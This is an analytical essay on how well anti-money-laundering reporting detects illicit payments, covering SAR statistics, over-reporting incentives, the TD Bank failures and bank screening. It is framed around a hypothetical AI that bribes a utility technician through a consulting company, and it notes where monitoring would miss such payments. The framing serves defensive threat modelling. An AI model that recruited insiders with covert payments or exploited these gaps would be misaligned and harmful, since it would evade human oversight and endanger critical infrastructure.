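Defenders of the reports emphasize how often filings are associated with investigations. The agency's press release, *IRS-CI data shows BSA filings are used in nearly all its investigations* (2026), is generous in its use of the word "used", because the 94% behind it is the share of cases in which agents searched the filings, whether or not they found anything. The release quotes the agency's chief, Guy Ficco, as saying that this data "is often the first signal that something isn't right." The 11.7%, the figure that bears most directly on his remark, comes last in the list of headline results. ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026) then repeated the association figures and Ficco's quotation but left out the 11.7%.

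Both also credited the filings with a 98% conviction rate. This can't be right as a measure of what filings add. IRS Criminal Investigation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives an overall conviction rate of 89%. If 88.6% of cases had a filing and 98% of those ended in conviction, the conviction rate for the remaining cases would have to be only about 19%. More likely, the two rates are defined differently, or they differ because one covers three years and the other covers one.

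Critics judge the reports by whether they start investigations. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Nicholas Anthony argues in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026) that the justification for mandatory reporting is that crime would otherwise go unnoticed. If most reports help only after investigators have noticed a crime some other way, he says, the police could get a warrant for the records instead. He recounts a former FinCEN director's story about asking the FBI what it did with the data and being told that the database was a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address.

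Anthony's distinction is fair, but a warrant for bank records is of limited use to an investigator who doesn't know which bank to send it to. About three-quarters of the agencies in GAO's survey considered the account information in CTRs very important. But 90% of agencies also said they could have used SARs in place of CTRs, so this is a better argument for SARs than for the much more numerous CTRs.

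Which measure matters for an AI's payments depends on whether anyone already suspects the person receiving them. If the utility has noticed its technician copying access codes, an investigator who searches his name and finds a SAR has learned something valuable, so association is the relevant measure. Otherwise the report has to start the case by itself, as happened in about one in nine of the tax investigators' cases.

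### Checking the "275 investigations"

Anthony's headline figure has become a convenient summary of the system's failure. His article doesn't show the full calculation, but it includes all the numbers needed. Multiplying his estimate of the number of IRS-CI cases by 11.7% and then by 89.3% gives exactly his figure.

| | With Anthony's total | With the actual total |
|---|---|---|
| IRS-CI cases opened in fiscal 2025 | 2,631 | 2,792 |
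| Originated from any filing (11.7%) | 308 | 327 |
| of which from a SAR (89.3%) | **275** | 292 |
| of which from a CTR (9.2%) | 28 | 30 |
| of which from a business's report of a cash payment (1.5%) | 5 | 5 |

The first problem is that Anthony estimated the total number of IRS investigations for 2025 by averaging earlier years, because he believed the IRS had not yet published it. IRS-CI had released the number in its annual report the previous December, and The Washington Times (2025) had printed it.

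Anthony also misread the percentages when he wrote that SARs initiated 11.7% of investigations and CTRs 9.2%. The 11.7% covers filings of every kind, and the 9.2% is a share of that 11.7%, so CTRs started only about 1% of cases. This fits what IRS-CI told GAO, that about 35 cases a year originated from CTRs between 2020 and 2022, close to the 30 in the table. If Anthony were right, the two kinds of report would have started about 550 cases, twice his headline figure of 275. He presents the 275 as the number of cases that began with any report, but it seems to count only those that began with a SAR.

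Correcting both errors raises the result from 275 to 327. That is 19% more, and it hardly damages his argument.

A bigger problem is that all of these cases belong to one agency, IRS-CI, which has about 2,000 special agents. FinCEN lists 464 agencies with access to its search tool, including the FBI. IRS-CI also takes part in teams across the country that review SARs and pass leads to whichever federal agency is best placed to follow them. When Anthony concludes that the reports "initiated only around 275 criminal investigations," he is treating IRS-CI's share as the national total, which is unknown but certainly larger.

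FinCEN reports that the FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" filings in 2025. Anthony supposes, for the sake of argument, that filings prompted all of those arrests, and divides by 28.7 million reports to get a success rate of 0.02%. He rightly complains that FinCEN didn't say how many FBI cases began with a filing. "Tied to" seems to mean association, and crediting the reports with all 5,957 arrests would be just as wrong as crediting them with only 275 investigations.

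The division is also misleading because it assumes that a successful case needs only one report. FinCEN gives annual awards to investigators who made good use of filings, and the 37 successful prosecutions nominated in 2025 involved reviewing 16,172 reports, an average of 437 per case. Award nominees are not typical, but a system in which every case drew on hundreds of reports would score badly on Anthony's measure even if every report were useful. His denominator also includes 21.5 million CTRs, which are not reports of suspicion, and 1.8 million declarations of foreign accounts, which account holders file rather than banks.

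On the corrected figures, IRS Criminal Investigation opened one case for about every 16,000 suspicious activity reports that firms filed in 2025, and one for about every 700,000 currency transaction reports. Counting other agencies' cases would improve both ratios, but probably not by enough to make a typical report likely to start an investigation.

### Missing data on outcomes

GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely don't record when they use suspicious activity reports or what effect the reports have on a case. In 2021, Congress ordered the Justice Department to give the Treasury yearly statistics on how often the reports contributed to arrests and convictions. None of the agencies the department contacted supplied them. Two agencies did track some of their use of the reports, but the department left their data out of its first annual report because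 it had no procedure for following up its requests.

The use of these reports is hard to measure, partly because it's unclear what to count. Some agencies told GAO they weren't sure what it means to "use" a report. An agent may search a name and find nothing new, or may find a bank account that leads to the rest of the evidence, and the case file may look the same either way. Some agencies also keep the reports out of court papers. When GAO surveyed agencies about CTRs, only about 13% reported tracking their use of them. Of the 23 that described how, two mentioned outcomes.

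In a broader review in February 2024, GAO looked for the results of money laundering investigations. Each agency has its own case management system, four separate systems track seized assets, and agencies that work on a case together may each record the same conviction. According to the best national figures, which come from federal prosecutors, about 820 to 1,200 defendants a year were found guilty in cases with money laundering charges from 2018 to 2022. These figures leave out defendants charged only with the underlying crime, such as drug trafficking, even if a SAR had led the police to them.

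GAO did find two figures that connect reports to results. In fiscal 2022, courts sentenced 267 defendants in IRS-CI cases that had begun with Bank Secrecy Act reports. In the closed investigations of the Justice Department's organized crime task forces, 86% of convictions came from cases whose investigators said they had used the reports. The first figure again measures origination and the second association, this time at the end of a case instead of the beginning, and the gap between them is just as wide.

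The government has made little progress since. The task forces' central office was building a shared database of outcomes when the Justice Department closed the office in July 2025. All three of GAO's 2024 recommendations, including one for government-wide data on outcomes, were still open at its latest update.

FinCEN surveys the people who search its database and publishes the results instead of data on outcomes. In 2025, about 1,400 people responded, and 91% said the information was valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN notes that the response rate was "below 80%." GAO found that between 8% and 10% of users answered this survey from 2018 to 2022, and only 2% or 3% answered a similar one about FinCEN's analytical products.

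In 2022, 9.7% of users responded to FinCEN's survey, and 92% of those asked about it said the data had led to the detection and deterrence of crime. The true share could be anywhere from about 9%, if every user who didn't respond disagreed, to about 99%, if they all agreed. It is probably toward the upper end, because GAO's survey about CTRs, which had a 60% response rate, found that 91% of agencies considered them important. But FinCEN's survey can't establish that, and agencies that get information for free have little reason to call it worthless.

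The survey is compatible with the origination figures, though Anthony thinks it contradicts them because 86% of respondents said they had used the data to open a new investigation or examination. The 86% is the share of respondents who had ever done so, while the 11.7% is a share of cases. An agent who has opened one case from a SAR and 20 from other sources can truthfully answer yes to the survey.

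### What the ratios leave out

The share of SARs that lead to an inquiry mainly measures how useful the reports are to the available investigators, given their other work. If Congress doubled the number of financial investigators, that share might rise from 4% to 7% or 8% even if banks changed nothing.

For the same reason, it is only a loose guide to precision, the share of flagged payments that are illicit. A SAR that nobody pursued may have described a real crime that was too small to justify an investigation. An investigator who did call the bank may have found that the money came from an inheritance. Measuring precision properly would require fully investigating a random sample of reports, and none of these counts is based on such a study.

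Follow-up rates also leave out the payments that no bank flagged, which is a larger gap. Suppose two banks each file 100 SARs, and four from each bank lead to an inquiry. One bank has overlooked 10 criminal customers and the other has overlooked 10,000, yet their follow-up rates are identical. Their ratios of alerts to reports are also identical if their software produces the same number of alerts. The follow-up rate therefore can't show whether banks catch or miss most illicit payments.

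The association figures come closest to filling this gap. Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If 30% of a second catch carry marks, and the second catch was independent of the first, then the first catch probably included about 30% of the lake's fish. A bank's SAR can serve as the mark, and the cases that IRS-CI opened for other reasons can serve as the second catch. About 89.6% of its cases in 2025 did not begin with a SAR. The main suspect had a SAR in 79.7% of all cases, and subtracting the 10.4% that began with one leaves 69.3%, which is about 77% of the cases opened for other reasons. On this reasoning, banks had flagged roughly three-quarters of the offenders.

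That is far too optimistic as a detection rate. The second catch isn't independent of the first, because agents search the filings and may prefer to open cases where they find some. Some of the SARs will have followed a subpoena, and others may concern something unrelated to the crime. The method counts people rather than payments, so a suspect with one SAR and 200 unnoticed transfers counts as a success. Results also vary a good deal between agencies. FinCEN reports that the FBI could link between 15% and 48% of its active investigations to SARs or CTRs, depending on the program, with public corruption at 27%, although the FBI may be counting only one year's reports.

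Even so, the calculation is a useful corrective to the seizure rate. Authorities can recover 1% or 2% of criminal money even when banks have at some point reported a large share of the people investigators later pursue. But the calculation applies only to offenders who came to somebody's attention, and the tax service's suspects have often moved large sums for years. A technician who took $8,000 once, and whose bank and employer never suspected him, would not appear in the banks' reports or the tax service's cases.

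## Why monitoring finds so little

Some of the reasons a bank might miss such a technician would apply to any monitoring system. Others come from how legislators, regulators and banks have set up the current one. Anyone watching for payments from an AI would face the first set of problems, but could try to build a system that avoids the second.

### Rarity

Most customers are honest, so even fairly accurate monitoring produces mostly false alarms. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, which is the share of innocent accounts that monitoring flags. Then

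precision = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 accounts, and criminals use 1,000 of them. Its monitoring flags half of the criminal accounts and 2% of the rest. That gives 500 true alerts and 19,980 false ones, so the precision is 500 ÷ 20,480, or 2.4%.

The alerts provide a lot of information even though most are false. A flagged account has a 2.4% chance of being criminal, 24 times the 0.1% chance for an account picked at random.

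Better software helps less than one might hope. If the bank caught every criminal account instead of half of them, precision would rise to only 4.8%. Halving the false alarms would have the same effect. If the bank still caught half of the criminal accounts, it could flag only about one innocent account in 2,000, instead of one in 50, for half of its alerts to be right. That would be difficult because so many unusual payments are innocent.

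Human review raises precision but lowers the share of criminal accounts detected. Suppose the bank's reviewers escalate 80% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 400 criminal accounts and 999 innocent ones, a precision of 29%. But the bank detects 40% of the criminal accounts instead of 50%, because the reviewers dismissed 100 that had been correctly flagged.

Rarity makes a bank miss criminal accounts only indirectly, through the cost of reviewing false alarms. The software in this example would flag half of the criminal accounts whether there were ten of them or 100,000. But if the bank could afford to review only a quarter of its alerts, and chose them at random, its reviewers would see 125 of the 1,000 criminal accounts. A real bank is more likely to raise its dollar thresholds to reduce the number of alerts, which lets smaller payments through.

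One cause of the low yield is that criminals are rare among bank customers. The people who design a monitoring system can't change that, but they can sometimes choose to watch a smaller group in which crime is less rare.

### The incentive to over-report

Regulators fine banks for failing to report suspicious payments, but not for reporting innocent ones. The economist Előd Takáts built a mathematical model of what this does to the reports. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, considers a single payment that is probably legitimate but may be money laundering:

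1. The bank decides whether to spend money on monitoring. If it does, it gets a signal, high or low, that is right more often than not.
2. A bank that has monitored the payment decides whether to report it, which also costs something.
3. The government sees whether there is a report, but not how strong the bank's suspicion was. It then decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

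Takáts also assumes that nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew at the time, so the bank can't defend itself by showing that the payment looked innocent.

Now consider a bank that gets a low signal. The payment is very likely fine, but the bank can't be certain. It will report the payment anyway if

(chance that the payment is laundering) × (chance that the government finds out) × (fine) > (cost of a report).

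Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. Then about one in 9,000 payments with a low signal is laundering. If the government would uncover one in 20 unreported cases, and a report costs $100 in staff time, the bank will report even payments it considers innocent once the fine exceeds about $18 million. Takáts lists American fines of $24 million to $50 million from 2004 and 2005, although regulators imposed those for broader failures than one missed payment.

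In the model, when fines are very low, the bank skips monitoring and risks the fine. In a middle range, it monitors and reports only the high signals, which is what the government wants. Above that range, it reports everything, and the government learns nothing from the reports. Laundering is then no more likely to end in prosecution than if banks filed no reports. Society is worse off than with no fines, because banks still pay for monitoring and paperwork.

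The middle range may not exist. If reporting costs far less than monitoring, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor will also make it report everything. With the numbers above, a suitable fine exists only if monitoring a payment costs at most about eight times as much as reporting it. Takáts therefore proposed charging banks a fee for each report, as well as reducing fines. He also found that fines should be lower for more harmful kinds of laundering, because the government investigates those kinds more intensively and a bank that stays silent about them already runs a greater risk of a fine.

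The American record up to 2004 fits the model. Fines rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. SAR filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year afterward, yet money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999. In 2005, FinCEN complained that firms increasingly seemed to file reports whether or not they had found anything suspicious. But these data cover only a few years in one country, and prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as investigators moving to terrorism cases after September 2001.

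Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) provide a more direct test in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, comparing changes at inspected Italian banks with changes at other banks over the same period. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This counts against the idea that more pressure always produces worse reports. It doesn't refute Takáts, whose model predicts that pressure helps up to a point, which the Italian banks may not have reached. Nobody has shown how many of the 4.8 million SARs that American firms now file each year are defensive.

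Over-reporting is a design fault that mainly reduces precision. A bank that reported every customer would have a detection rate of 100%. Defensive reporting can therefore help explain why investigators follow up so few reports, but not why a bank would fail to flag a payment.

Some recent reforms may weaken the incentive to over-report. In the model, that incentive depends on how much more it costs a bank to file a report than not to file. The guidance that FinCEN and the bank regulators issued in October 2025 lowers the cost of not filing, because banks need not document that decision. This works like a small version of Takáts's reporting fee. From July 2027, an EU rule will require banks to hold suspected payments. It could have a similar effect, because a bank that reports an honest customer will also have to delay that customer's payment. Neither reform reduces the fines for missed reports.

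Raising the American reporting thresholds, which the Treasury has been considering, would cut the number of reports more directly. But if the $5,000 threshold for SARs doubled, the technician's bank would no longer have to report a one-off suspicious payment of $8,000.

### Missing feedback

A bank that files a SAR seldom learns whether its suspicion was right. It can check its software against its own reviewers' decisions, but not against what customers were really doing. If reviewers always accept an invoice for "site assessment" as a good explanation, and the bank adjusts its software to avoid alerts they dismiss, the software will stop flagging such payments, including any that are bribes.

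For its 2024 review, GAO held seven group interviews with 46 representatives of banks, casinos and other firms. All seven groups wanted law enforcement to give more feedback on reports. Six wanted more detailed warning signs that they could program into their monitoring systems. One casino representative said FinCEN had last issued guidance for casinos in 2008 and had never updated it for online gambling.

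GAO didn't choose a representative sample, and firms have an interest in blaming the government for their false alarms. But the government has given a similar account. FinCEN's acting director told Congress in 2023 that giving firms meaningful individual feedback would require money for a substantial number of new positions.

FinCEN publishes an unranked list of national priorities: corruption, cybercrime, terrorist financing, fraud, transnational criminal organizations, drug trafficking, human trafficking and smuggling, and the financing of weapons proliferation. Three of the groups told GAO the list was too broad to help them focus, and it's hard to see which customers it would let a bank safely ignore. Even when FinCEN asks banks to search for a particular suspect, a bank that finds a match isn't told why investigators are interested in that person.

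Banks get little feedback from agencies, mostly because of how the system is designed and funded. Better design and more money wouldn't fix all of this, because investigations can take years and some of what they uncover has to stay secret. Feedback is also scarce for crimes that investigators rarely solve. If no one has ever caught a certain kind of payment, no agency can tell banks what it looks like.

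### Partial views of a payment chain

The consulting company's bank knows where the company gets its money and that it has paid $8,000 to an individual. The technician's bank knows that he works for a utility and that the payment is unusual for him. Someone who knew all of this might be alarmed, but each bank sees only part of it.

Section 314(b) of the Patriot Act lets American banks share such information with each other and protects them from lawsuits if they do, but participation is voluntary. According to GAO, FinCEN reported in 2020 that firms had mentioned the program in over 17,000 SARs. Even if firms had filed all of those in one year, they would be less than half a percent of today's annual total. Representatives in three of the groups said that other institutions sometimes answer after the 30-day deadline for filing a report, or don't answer at all. The program also helps only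 if a bank is already suspicious enough to ask.

Each bank sees only part of a payment chain by design, which is not always a mistake. *Anti-Money Laundering: Opportunities for Improvement* (2024), by the law professor Kathryn Judge and the economist Anil Kashyap, describes a tension between effective AML controls, civil liberties and people's access to financial services. A database that showed every bank the whole chain would also reveal a great deal about innocent people. Judge and Kashyap think there is considerable room for improvement before those tradeoffs become unavoidable.

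Parts of the chain may also lie outside banks, where supervision is weaker. FinCEN leaves the supervision of money transmitters and similar businesses to the IRS, and Judge and Kashyap cite reports that the IRS does this badly except where taxes are involved. FinCEN made clear in 2013 that AML duties covered cryptocurrency businesses, but compliance seems to have stayed quite low for years. If the AI's money passed through such a firm on its way to the consulting company, the company's bank might see only a transfer from a payment firm.

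### Too few people to read the reports

FIUs have few staff for the number of reports they receive. Ferwerda collected staff figures, mostly for 2010 to 2012, for all 27 countries then in the EU. Their FIUs employed about 960 people in total, including 17 in Germany and 104 in Italy. These figures are old, but a sixfold difference between two large economies suggests that staffing depends more on political choices than on the amount of crime. For a hypothetical country of 10 million people, he attributed only about €2.9 million of the €44 million annual cost of AML policy to the FIU.

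In its 2024 budget request, the US agency FinCEN asked for 40 more staff and another $18.2 million to finish carrying out a reform law that Congress had passed three years earlier. If reading a suspicious activity report took ten minutes, reading all 4.8 million would take 800,000 hours. That would occupy more than 400 people full time for a year and leave them no time to investigate anything.

Understaffing at the financial intelligence unit (FIU) explains low rates of follow-up and seizure. It does not directly affect how many illicit payments banks flag, although it leaves fewer people to give banks the feedback they lack. Governments could fix the understaffing by hiring more people, or banks could ease it by filing fewer useless reports.

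### Monitoring that never took place

Everything so far assumes that banks run the monitoring the law requires, but TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, mostly did not. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to break the Bank Secrecy Act. IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), a copy of the official announcement, states that the bank did not monitor about $18.3 trillion in transactions, 92% of its total volume, between January 2018 and April 2024.

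The largest gaps were in ordinary domestic payments. The bank did not automatically monitor most checks, or payments through the automated clearing house (ACH), the network that carries wages, bill payments and many transfers between individuals. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), AML staff proposed a rule for domestic ACH payments in 2012, but a senior manager rejected it. An internal assessment in 2017 noted that no such monitoring existed. Later assessments wrongly recorded that it did, because the bank never tested which transactions its system covered.

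Some of the rules TD Bank did have could hardly ever produce an alert. Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, had a limit of $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days. The bank monitored Zelle with a rule written for wire transfers, which flagged a personal account that received at least $10,000 in five business days. To trigger it, a single sender would have had to send the full 30-day limit within those five days.

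Cost was the main reason. The bank's AML managers listed keeping the program within a "flat cost paradigm" among their accomplishments. In 2018, they had more than 70,000 alerts waiting for review, and the global head of AML responded partly by looking for ways to make reviews less rigorous. When staff wanted to update the list of high-risk countries, senior managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of false alarms. The bank later estimated that it would need almost three times as many AML staff to handle the alerts from a new system with proper coverage. Because crime is rare, most alerts are false, and reviewing them is expensive. A bank that wants to save money therefore has a strong reason not to generate alerts, even though it then misses criminal payments.

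Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. One network processed over $470 million and gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 to keep its transactions going, or about $1 for every $8,000 laundered. A supposed heating and air-conditioning company had told the bank that its sales were at most $500,000 a year. More than $3.5 million passed through its accounts in nine months, and the bank reported it only after law enforcement contacted the bank. The mismatch between stated sales and account activity was much larger than the one in the technician's account.

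The bank also processed over 3,000 transactions worth more than $300 million for a Ponzi scheme between 2018 and 2023. It began filing SARs only after an inquiry from law enforcement in 2021, and those early SARs covered about 1% of the suspicious activity. In 2024, it filed a SAR that covered about 98% of the transactions. An agency that counted SARs associated with its suspects could have treated this case as a success for bank reporting, even though investigators had alerted the bank.

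FinCEN had already fined TD Bank in 2013 for failing to report an earlier Ponzi scheme. In Takáts's terms, the bank behaved as if the expected fines were too low to make monitoring worthwhile. The same law can therefore produce too many reports at one bank and too few at another. The 2024 penalties were far larger: nearly $1.9 billion in the criminal case and a record $1.3 billion from FinCEN. FinCEN also required a consultant to review old transactions for reports the bank should have filed. Penalties that large may persuade other banks to monitor properly, or to report more customers just in case.

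FinCEN found that TD Bank knowingly spent about a tenth as much on AML as its peers, so the 92% figure can't be generalized to other American banks. But some of TD's gaps lasted more than a decade even though regulators examined the bank regularly, so it's hard to rule out smaller gaps at other banks.

This cause lies entirely in how banks and regulators run the system. If the technician had been a TD Bank customer in 2022 and the consulting company had paid him by ACH, the automated system would almost certainly not have examined the $8,000. That failure would not be evidence of how hard the payment was to recognize. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal to judge banks' programs more by results than by paperwork targets the right weakness, since parts of TD Bank's program looked adequate on paper. But examiners would need to know what a bank's monitoring achieves to apply the proposal well, and agencies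 still collect very little data on that.

### Screening at the door

Banks are also supposed to screen customers before opening accounts for them. International rules require a "risk-based approach," in which a bank examines riskier customers more closely. To test whether banks do this, three political scientists asked thousands of banks for accounts, in a study described in *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021).

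The researchers legally set up a dozen shell companies in different countries. They then emailed about 5,000 banks, taken from the membership list of the network that carries international transfers, and about 7,000 firms that form and sell shell companies and often help clients get bank accounts. They approached each bank three times, three months apart, and each firm once, about 22,000 approaches in all. Every email came from a consultancy that wanted to send and receive international transfers. It asked what an account would cost, how long it would take to open and which documents the bank would need.

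The emails contained no false statements, although they didn't mention that they were part of a study. The researchers varied three things at random:

- **Risk.** Some companies came from places that regulators associate with corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others from places that looked harmless.
- **Wording.** Some emails mentioned international standards or the penalties for breaking them, and some asked for secrecy.
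- **Reward.** The company's recent business was more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

When the researchers emailed harmless questions beforehand, about 75% of the banks and 60% of the company-formation firms didn't reply, so silence can't be counted as a refusal of a risky customer. The useful comparison is whether riskier companies got fewer replies, fewer offers or stricter requests for identification than harmless ones.

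In the published version of their study, *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) report that banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost the same at every stage, from answering the email to identifying the owner. The draft found that company-formation firms were similarly insensitive to risk. The researchers had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results, and they expected banks to be very sensitive to risk.

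Greed doesn't explain this well, because offering 60 times as much business made no significant difference either. Findley and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that banks follow routines. An employee with a standard reply and a checklist sends the same reply to everyone. That would be a design fault, since the rules require individual judgments from banks, which train their staff to avoid making them. The draft also cites a 2011 survey by the British regulator, which found that over half of the banks had failed to make the required extra checks on high-risk customers, with some explaining that the customers were "very nice."

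The experiment is unusually good evidence because the banks were real and didn't know anyone was testing them. But it measures whether banks distinguish between customers, not how strict they are. A bank that demands a certified passport from every company and a bank that asks nobody for one would both look insensitive to risk. A bank that answers an email also hasn't opened an account yet, and it might discover more during later checks. The companies belonged to a legitimate consultant, so even a thorough investigation would have found no crime.

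An AI that wanted an account for its consulting company would probably approach a bank the same way, by email and with a plausible business. The experiment suggests that if the AI could supply the owner's identity documents, a suspicious choice of country would do little to increase the bank's scrutiny.

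## When financial searches find much more

The searches described so far began without a particular payment or person to look for. The same banks and agencies find far more when somebody gives them one, as two American programs show. One program starts from a fraud victim's complaint and the other from a suspect's name.

### When a victim reports the payment

Suppose an accountant at a manufacturer gets an email that appears to come from a supplier and asks her to pay its next bill into a new account abroad. She sends $400,000 and learns the next day that the supplier never wrote to her. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program handles cases like this, and FinCEN (2026) describes the steps:

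1. The company or its bank files a complaint with law enforcement, such as the FBI.
2. Law enforcement reviews the complaint and may refer it to FinCEN.
3. FinCEN contacts the FIU in the country that received the money and encourages it to stop the payment and send the money back.

The complaint must give the name and number of the account that received the money, the bank that holds it, the date and the amount, so nobody has to search for the payment. The authorities only have to reach the money before the fraudster moves it on, and their chances are best if the victim complains within 72 hours.

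In fiscal 2025, victims reported $362.6 million to the program, and foreign authorities froze $182.2 million, or 50%, according to FinCEN's annual review. Half of the frozen money came from the kind of email fraud in the example. Victims got back $95.5 million, about 26% of what they had reported. They may recover more later, but probably not all of the frozen money, because victims have got back only 56% of the money frozen since 2015.

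The 50% isn't directly comparable to the estimates of 2% or less, because it is a share of money that a victim had already identified. Those estimates are for all criminal money, most of which nobody ever reports. In the earlier algebra, the 50% corresponds to *r*, the share of flagged money that authorities go on to seize. It doesn't measure *d*, the detection rate, because the victims did the detecting.

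It is still useful evidence about *r*. If authorities can freeze half of the money even after it has gone abroad, slow and vague information probably explains a good part of the low interception rate. Investigators have a much worse chance of freezing the money when a suspicious activity report arrives weeks after the payment.

The program's cases are not typical of fraud, though. Law enforcement referred only 392 cases to FinCEN that year, and the 815 transactions in them averaged about $445,000. Officials may not refer a small loss, or one that the victim noticed after two months. The share frozen would probably be lower if they referred every complaint.

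A recruitment payment usually has no victim to complain, since the payer and the technician both want the money to arrive. But a worker who refuses an offer might tell his employer. And if an AI took the money from a company whose bills it was supposed to pay, the company might eventually notice the loss and report it as theft. The report would include the account that received the money, which could be the technician's.

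### When investigators have a name

Section 314(a) of the Patriot Act lets investigators look for a suspect's accounts at thousands of financial institutions at once, through a list of names that FinCEN sends to banks about every two weeks.

To put someone on the list, an agency must certify that it has credible evidence of terrorism or money laundering, according to FinCEN's *Requirement for Information Sharing Between Government Agencies and Financial Institutions (“314(a)”)*. In a laundering case, the agency must also certify that the matter is significant and that it couldn't find the information by traditional methods. FinCEN then posts the suspect's name, address and other identifying details on a secure website.

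Each bank searches for accounts the suspect has held in the past 12 months, and for transactions in the past six months that didn't go through an account. It ticks a box next to the name if it finds a match, and doesn't reply if it finds nothing. A tick gives investigators "lead information only," according to FinCEN's fact sheet on the program, and they still need a subpoena or another legal order to get the records.

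In fiscal 2025, 114 agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and organizations. FinCEN sent the requests to 13,887 institutions and received 64,259 positive responses, an average of more than nine per subject. Fourteen of the 37 prosecutions nominated for FinCEN's annual awards that year had used the program.

The yield of 314(a) depends heavily on what the matches are divided by. If every institution searched for every subject, they made about 96 million searches in total, and only about one in 1,500 produced a match. That rate is a poor measure of the program, because nobody expects a suspect to have accounts at 14,000 institutions.

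A match also doesn't mean the bank has found a crime. An honest person with a checking account at one bank, a credit card at another and a car loan at a third would produce three positive responses. Some matches may be to the wrong person. When FinCEN asked for comments on the program in 2025, six of the eight organizations that discussed it wanted more identifying details in each request, to reduce false matches. Subjects could also vary widely around the average of nine, with a few companies holding dozens of accounts and other subjects holding none.

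Above all, the investigators supply the names. A criminal whom nobody suspects never gets on the list, so he can't appear among the matches or the failures. The figures show that banks are good at finding accounts when given a name, but not how often they recognize a criminal by his payments.

Suppose the utility catches its technician copying access codes. A 314(a) request might then reveal an account he had opened at a distant bank for his consulting fees, though probably not one in his brother's name. A request about the consulting company could be even more valuable, because once investigators knew where it banked, they could subpoena its records and see everyone else it had paid. But to make either request, they would have to certify that they suspected money laundering or terrorism, and evidence of bribery alone might not be enough.

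### When the group to watch is small

Even without a suspect, investigators may know which group to search. The operator of a power grid or a data center can list everyone with a badge or a login. Suppose there are 20,000 such workers, and an AI has bribed five of them. Suppose also that monitoring their accounts has the same error rates as in the earlier example of a bank with a million accounts, so it flags half of the bribed workers and 2% of the others.

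| | Bank | Workforce | Workforce, with a tenth of the false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts or people watched | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| True cases | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Base rate | 0.1% | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| True alerts | 500 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| False alerts | 19,980 | 400 | 40 |
| Precision | 2.4% | 0.6% | 6% |

Precision is lower for the workforce than for the bank because, in this example, bribed workers are a quarter as common among staff as criminals are among customers. Watching a smaller group raises precision only if the people being sought are more common in it, and they may not be.

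The operator's workload is much smaller than the bank's. If each alert takes two hours to review, the bank needs about 20 people working full time for a year, while the operator needs one person for about five months. The operator can also give that person better information than a bank's reviewer has. The operator's reviewer could check whether the technician declared his consulting work or has been entering substations at odd hours, or could ask him who the client is.

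Even a reviewer with no such advantages would narrow the list. In the bank example, reviewers escalated 80% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. The same rates here would leave about 22 people, two of whom had taken bribes. An operator could investigate 22 people thoroughly. If false alarms fell tenfold, it would need to investigate only about four people, two of them guilty.

Reducing false alarms doesn't by itself uncover more bribed workers, since the software misses half of them in both cases. But it would free up reviewers, so the operator could loosen the software's settings until the reviewers were busy again, and catch some of the workers the software had been missing.

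How much the missed half matters depends on the plot. If the AI needs only one worker, the software has a 50% chance of flagging him. If the AI needs all five, and the software's chances of flagging each are independent, it will flag at least one about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). Investigators could then trace the payer and look for the other four. But if the AI pays all five in the same way, and the software can't recognize that kind of payment, it could easily miss all of them.

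The example understates the difficulty in some ways. Its 400 false alerts come from a single round of monitoring. If monthly checks each flagged a different 2% of the honest workers, they would produce 4,800 false alerts a year. Someone would also need permission to see the accounts. The utility doesn't normally know what its workers receive from other people, so either the banks would have to tell it, or it would have to tell the banks whom to watch. Searching for the five dishonest workers this way would expose the finances of the 19,995 honest ones.

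### Machine learning at a working bank

A tenfold cut in false alarms would be ambitious, but one bank has reported getting about halfway there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, describe a system that their employer, the Singapore bank OCBC, uses to find money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. The system is close in scale to the workforce example, scoring between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, of which three full-time analysts can investigate about 100.

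OCBC previously used fixed rules, each based on one or two features of an account, such as how many payments it made or how many people it dealt with. The new system uses machine learning to work out from past cases which combinations of features point to a mule. It combines 280 measures, such as the ratio of incoming to outgoing money over the past week and the past six months. A language model then writes a short explanation of each alert for the analysts.

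Analysts confirmed 61% of alerts as mules under the old rules and 89% under the new system, while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. Confirmed mules therefore rose from about 129 to 269 a month, and false alarms fell from about 82 to 33. The number of false alarms per confirmed mule fell about fivefold.

These results are unusually valuable because they involve real customers, but they come from the bank's own staff, cover the system's first month, and weren't produced by a controlled trial. The analysts who decide whether an alert is correct have usually just read the software's explanation for it, which might make them more inclined to agree.

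The 89% also doesn't measure what share of the mules the model found, because a system that flags only the 100 most suspicious cases in 25,000 can be right about nearly all of them and still miss most of the mules. Zhang and colleagues report that the model found 82% of the mules in a test on earlier data, but the test covered only cases that someone had reviewed, so it left out mules who had never attracted attention.

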